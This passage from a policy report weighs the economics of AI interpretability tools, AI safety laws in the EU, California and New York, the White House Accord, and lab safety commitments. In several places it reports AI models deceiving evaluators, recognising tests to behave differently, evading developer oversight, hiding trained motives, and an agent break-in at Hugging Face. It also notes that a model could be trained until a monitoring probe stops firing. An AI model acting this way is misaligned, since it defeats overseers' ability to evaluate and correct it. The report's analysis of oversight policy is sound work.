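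Customers who use the same open model can often get interpretability tools for it free, which makes it harder for Goodfire to sell them. Goodfire has given away autoencoders for open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and Google and Alibaba have published autoencoders for their own. The customers with the most reason to pay are those with a model nobody else has, and R is the larger part of their bill. Silico's agent is therefore more important to Goodfire's business than any autoencoder, because it could reduce R for every customer. Reading neurons directly, as Tigges and colleagues did, would reduce R further.

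### Handing over the weights

Goodfire can work on very large models if it has the weights, and its staff have demonstrated steering on Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Businesses that rent a closed model can't give Goodfire access to the model's internals. Rakuten's sidecar partly solves this problem because it reads the text and doesn't need access to the main model. It can detect personal data in a message, but it can't show whether the main model is hiding something.

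A lab that owns its weights worries instead about how Goodfire might use records of its work. Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, customers keep ownership of their models and data, which Goodfire may use only to provide the service. But Goodfire receives a permanent licence to use records of the customer's work on the platform, including prompts, experiments and results, to improve and train its product. When it does so, it mustn't identify the customer or reveal confidential information.

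A clause like this helps a supplier spread its costs, since each customer's experiments can make the agent better for the next one. It also gives a frontier lab a reason not to use the supplier, because a list of the experiments that worked could help a competitor even without the lab's name on it.

The standard terms also limit Goodfire's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company with five Silico users could recover at most $60,000 if its model leaked, while a frontier model might have cost $500 million to train. However, a large customer can negotiate different terms in its order, and Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that an independent security audit of the company found no exceptions.

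OpenAI's arrangement avoids much of the problem by having Goodfire's researchers work on the models in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, so the weights don't have to leave the building. But specialists who work inside one lab can't easily work for its rivals at the same time, so Goodfire would need more specialists for each lab it added.

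## What laws and public programmes ask of AI developers

As of December 2026, none of the main laws on advanced AI in the EU, California or New York requires developers to examine a model's internal computations. EU law comes closest, because it requires results that interpretability could help a lab achieve. The two state laws mostly require disclosure. The White House Accord, which covers the largest American labs, is voluntary.

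### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

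A lab can currently meet the evaluation duty with black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. But Article 55 ties that duty to the state of the art, so if most leading labs began checking model internals before release, the Commission could argue that the law already requires such checks.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a recognised way to show compliance. Its safety chapter includes question sets, red-teaming and deliberately misaligned test models among its examples of evaluation methods, but not interpretability. But signatories must reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by hiding what it can do. Anthropic's suppression test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which steered the model away from recognising that it was being tested, would be useful evidence on this point. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the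 safety chapter.

A separate part of the Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. A supplier can meet much of this requirement without interpretability, by providing clear instructions and an honest account of the system's accuracy.

EU fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a lab with $20 billion in revenue. If interpretability lowered the chance of such a fine by one percentage point, it would save the lab $6 million on average, more than the $5 million assumed earlier for a set of feature dictionaries. It would not lower that chance for a lab that can satisfy the Commission with ordinary tests.

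### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. A developer that included probes or dictionaries in its framework would have to use them as described, but it could instead include only black-box tests.

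SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases where a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Cases that occur in a test designed to provoke this behaviour are excluded. Interpretability could help a lab recognise reportable cases, but it could also give the lab more incidents to report, which is a small reason not to look for them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a tool that cut the chance of one violation by ten percentage points would save at most $100,000 in expected penalties.

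New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A lab would have had to justify its view of how its model would behave, and evidence from the model's internals might have helped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

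| Rule | Names interpretability? | Requires a result it could help meet? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | No | Yes, evaluating and reducing systemic risk | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Not among its example evaluation methods | Yes, including less deception during tests | Voluntary route to compliance |
| California SB 53 | No | Only what the developer promises in its own framework | Yes |
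| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | Much as in California | Yes, from 2027 |
| White House Accord | Not in its four commitments | Yes, monitoring alignment | No |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. According to the passages quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the companies agreed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". They also promised that an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would each check that this monitoring works, and that a committee of independent directors would oversee both.

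A probe that monitors for misbehaviour during training would fit the first promise well. But the auditor checks whether the controls a company has chosen work as intended, so a lab that never examines its models' internals could still pass.

The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies have since agreed with the administration:

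- By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first board review.

The roadmaps are the likeliest place for a company to commit itself to interpretability. No date applies to the auditors' findings.

The Accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. An auditor with no experience of model internals is unlikely to ask for evidence about them.

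The administration announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Better interpretability tools would weaken that defence by making it easier for outsiders to investigate a model.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the signatories accepted it might eventually make sense to turn their promises into law. But a federal law could be weaker than the state laws it replaced. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

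Federal testing of new models is voluntary too. EY, the accounting firm, describes agreements from May 2026 that give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, early access to several developers' models. In June Trump signed an order creating a wider scheme for reviewing models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the tests examined the models' internals.

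### Promises with dates

Anthropic has made more specific promises about interpretability than any other lab. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is weeks away, or a year away if he meant the end of 2027. The goal still seems far off, since the auditing agent on Anthropic's own benchmark usually failed to find the hidden motive without access to the training data.

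A second promise appeared in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. On 19 February 2026 the company promised to assess each significantly more capable model before public release, using both interpretability and other techniques, with interpretability providing "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the wording and the target date, 1 October 2026. Anthropic had high confidence in the rest of the assessment plan but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, because studying a new model's internals might take longer than the time available before release.

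On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that all recent system cards featured evidence from interpretability. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. Anthropic therefore partly kept its promise. The most demanding part of the goal was for interpretability to add something that behavioural tests would have missed, and Anthropic didn't address this in its short account. The system cards provide some evidence that it did, since the suppression test on Sonnet 4.5 revealed harmful actions that ordinary tests had not.

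The same goal included reviewing samples of training data for conflicts with Anthropic's principles. Anthropic found nothing that existing checks weren't catching, so it stopped running the review routinely. Intel's engineers had the same experience when they added proofs to a full testing programme. An interpretability check that mostly confirms the results of other tests would be just as easy to drop.

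Anthropic's roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment (Anthropic, 2026). The company describes its roadmaps as subject to change and says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a new plan to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI began a more limited programme in November, with Goodfire among its assessors.

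### Public money

The US government has endorsed interpretability more clearly in its research plans than in its rules. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on investing in interpretability, control and robustness. The section recommends a development programme led by DARPA with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), priority for these areas in the national research strategy, and a hackathon to test AI systems. It doesn't include a budget for these recommendations.

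White House officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). The most visible federal steps on frontier models in 2026 concerned access and testing. The largest related grant came in August 2025, within weeks of the plan, when the NSF committed $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, to help Ai2 build fully open models. The money wasn't specifically for interpretability, but it funds the kind of openness that let Goodfire trace a fault in Olmo to particular training examples.

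The NSF had earlier given about $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which lets researchers study large models on shared machines. Researchers send code that reads or changes a model's activations on the computer running it, so nobody has to copy the weights. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) asked the government to keep funding NDIF, provide dedicated computing and set up a standards group for interpretability. They argued that research on reasoning models had centred on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its own reasoning models. Bau directs NDIF and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both stood to gain from the proposal.

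Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million. Interpretability is one of about a dozen subjects it supports. Contributions from OpenAI and others had raised the fund to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 projects. The whole fund, roughly $36 million, is about a quarter of what Goodfire alone raised from investors that month. A grant of the maximum size, about $1.3 million, would cover a quarter of the assumed cost of dictionaries for one frontier model.

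Grants fund research whether or not it succeeds, while prizes and advance purchase commitments pay only for success. Governments and the Gates Foundation used an advance purchase commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, pledging $1.5 billion to buy doses that met a standard set beforehand. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published a proposal to use both grants and payment for success to fund interpretability.

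The sponsor would need an equally clear standard for interpretability. It could offer the money for an auditor that, without seeing the training data, finds at least half of the motives that researchers have secretly trained into a set of models. The starting point on Anthropic's benchmark is 12 to 15 per cent. Contestants might learn to find planted motives but still miss those that arise naturally, so the sponsor would have to keep changing how it plants the motives.

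### How four instruments would change the calculation

Public policy can add three more amounts to the top line of the break-even formula:

N = (F − G − pL − V − T) / (c_f − c_i)

G is public money towards the tools, V is the extra profit from contracts that require them, and T is the cost of other tests that the tools replace. The table uses the earlier figures of $5 million for F and $50,000 saved per fix, and its benefits are illustrative.

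| Instrument | Assumed benefit to the lab | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 |
| Subsidy or shared tools (G) | A grant of $1.3 million | 74 |
| Liability or insurance (pL) | Responsibility for another $200 million of harm, made 0.5 points less likely | 80 |
| Procurement rule (V) | A 10-point better chance of a contract with $40 million profit | 20 |
| Certification credit (T) | $500,000 of other tests dropped | 90 |

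A subsidy is the simplest of these. It also deals with the problem Arrow identified, because the public can pay for knowledge that benefits every lab. But a lab may build what the grant covers and then not use it. Sharing tools helps most with open models. A dictionary for a secret model is useful only to the lab that owns the model, although software, methods and trained researchers can move between labs.

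Liability makes a lab pay for more of the harm it causes. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reports. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product. People harmed by a defective product don't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. A manufacturer can generally still escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time wasn't enough to discover the defect. Each improvement in interpretability would make that defence harder to use, even for a lab that hadn't adopted the new tools.

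A lab sued for negligence could argue that it followed normal practice, the defence Hoare described for software companies. Looking inside a model can also create damaging evidence. If a lab's records show that a concealment feature was active before a release, a claimant's lawyer will ask why the lab released the model anyway. Legal protection for labs that investigate and promptly report what they find would reduce this problem.

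An insurer could charge a lab a regular premium for the same risk. Suppose the lab pays $4 million a year for insurance and gets 10 per cent off for monitoring activations. The discount would cover the cost of a $1.2 million probe in three years, but it would never cover dictionaries that cost $3 million for each new model. Insurers would need evidence that the monitoring reduces claims, and there have been few large claims to learn from. Since January 2026, standard American policy wording has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

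Procurement has the largest effect in the table because one contract can be worth far more than the tools cost. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI labs. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, an agreement worth the full $200 million would earn the $40 million assumed above. A July 2025 order already requires federal agencies to choose language models that are accurate, objective and ideologically neutral. But it lets suppliers show this with documents such as system prompts and evaluation results, and tells agencies to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. A buyer who wanted evidence from a model's internals would therefore have to ask for it.

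No AI regulator offers the kind of certification credit that let Airbus replace unit tests with proofs. Commercial certificates are developing, and Desai describes a new one for AI agents that includes technical tests every quarter. If a certifier let a lab with a validated probe skip some of those tests, the lab would save money each time. The certifier would first have to know how reliable the probe was, and the skipped tests would have to be expensive for the savings to matter.

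Three of the four instruments give labs a reason to produce the cheapest evidence that a court, buyer or certifier will accept. For that, a lab would usually choose a probe or a black-box test over a dictionary. Only the fourth, a subsidy, can fund dictionaries directly.

### Whether to require interpretability

Amodei's essay urged labs to invest much more in interpretability but argued against making it compulsory so soon, because the field was so young that it wasn't clear what a law should require. Events since then support that caution, as a rule written in 2024 might well have named sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind made a lower priority within about a year. Auditors face a similar problem with every kind of test. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating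 them.

A legislature can require a result rather than a technique, as aviation authorities do. It might require a lab to show that a model's good behaviour in tests doesn't depend on recognising that it is being tested. One lab could suppress that recognition by steering the model, while another could build tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. This is better than mandating dictionaries, but it requires officials who can judge whether either demonstration succeeded.

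A lab could also meet a mandate by filling a chapter of its system card with hand-picked features, yet learn nothing about the model. Worse, a lab that had to pass a particular probe could train the model until the probe stopped responding, whether or not the behaviour had changed. The best protection is for outside auditors to keep their own probes secret and to test the lab's methods on models with planted faults. Both measures cost money, and the second requires a new faulty model whenever the lab learns to recognise the old ones.

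The objection about value for money is harder to answer. Anthropic's roadmap also included a black-box testing goal, which was to build an automated system that could match outside hackers at getting past its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the hackers on 24 combinations of question and classifier. The system did better on 23 and tied on one, and it took one or two days where the hackers had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished this goal almost three months early, but retired the goal that included interpretability.

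Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. Tests can reveal 90 of them, but the other 10 stay hidden because the model recognises tests. The first million dollars of black-box testing finds 70 faults, and each further million finds half of the remaining visible faults, so 10, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If a million dollars of interpretability finds 13 per cent of the hidden faults, about the success rate on Anthropic's benchmark, it finds 1.3. On these assumptions, a lab should spend four million dollars on black-box testing before it spends anything on interpretability.

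The answer changes if hidden faults do more damage than visible ones. If each is ten times as harmful, finding 1.3 of them is worth as much as finding 13 visible faults, and interpretability should come straight after the first million. The number of hidden faults may also grow as models get better at recognising tests and at reasoning without writing anything down. Lindsey expects interpretability to help anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, which black-box tests of a finished model can't do. These are good reasons for a lab to spend some money on interpretability, but they aren't yet enough for a legislator to decide how much to require.

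Cost matters more for small developers. A requirement that cost $5 million would be trivial for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. California's main duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold, and the EU's only to models above a threshold of training computation. An interpretability mandate could use similar thresholds.

A more modest rule would require access without prescribing a method. After an incident, the lab would have to keep the model involved and let approved investigators record its activations. METR had no such access to the main model in the Hugging Face case. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which would cost $40 a month to store at the price used earlier. Running the model for investigators and guarding it against theft would cost much more, though a system like NDIF's would let investigators work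 without taking a copy.

Such a rule would be more useful than a dictionary mandate if today's techniques turned out to be the wrong ones, because investigators could use whatever worked best at the time. But it wouldn't require a lab to examine a model's internals before releasing it. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support deeper access for outside evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.
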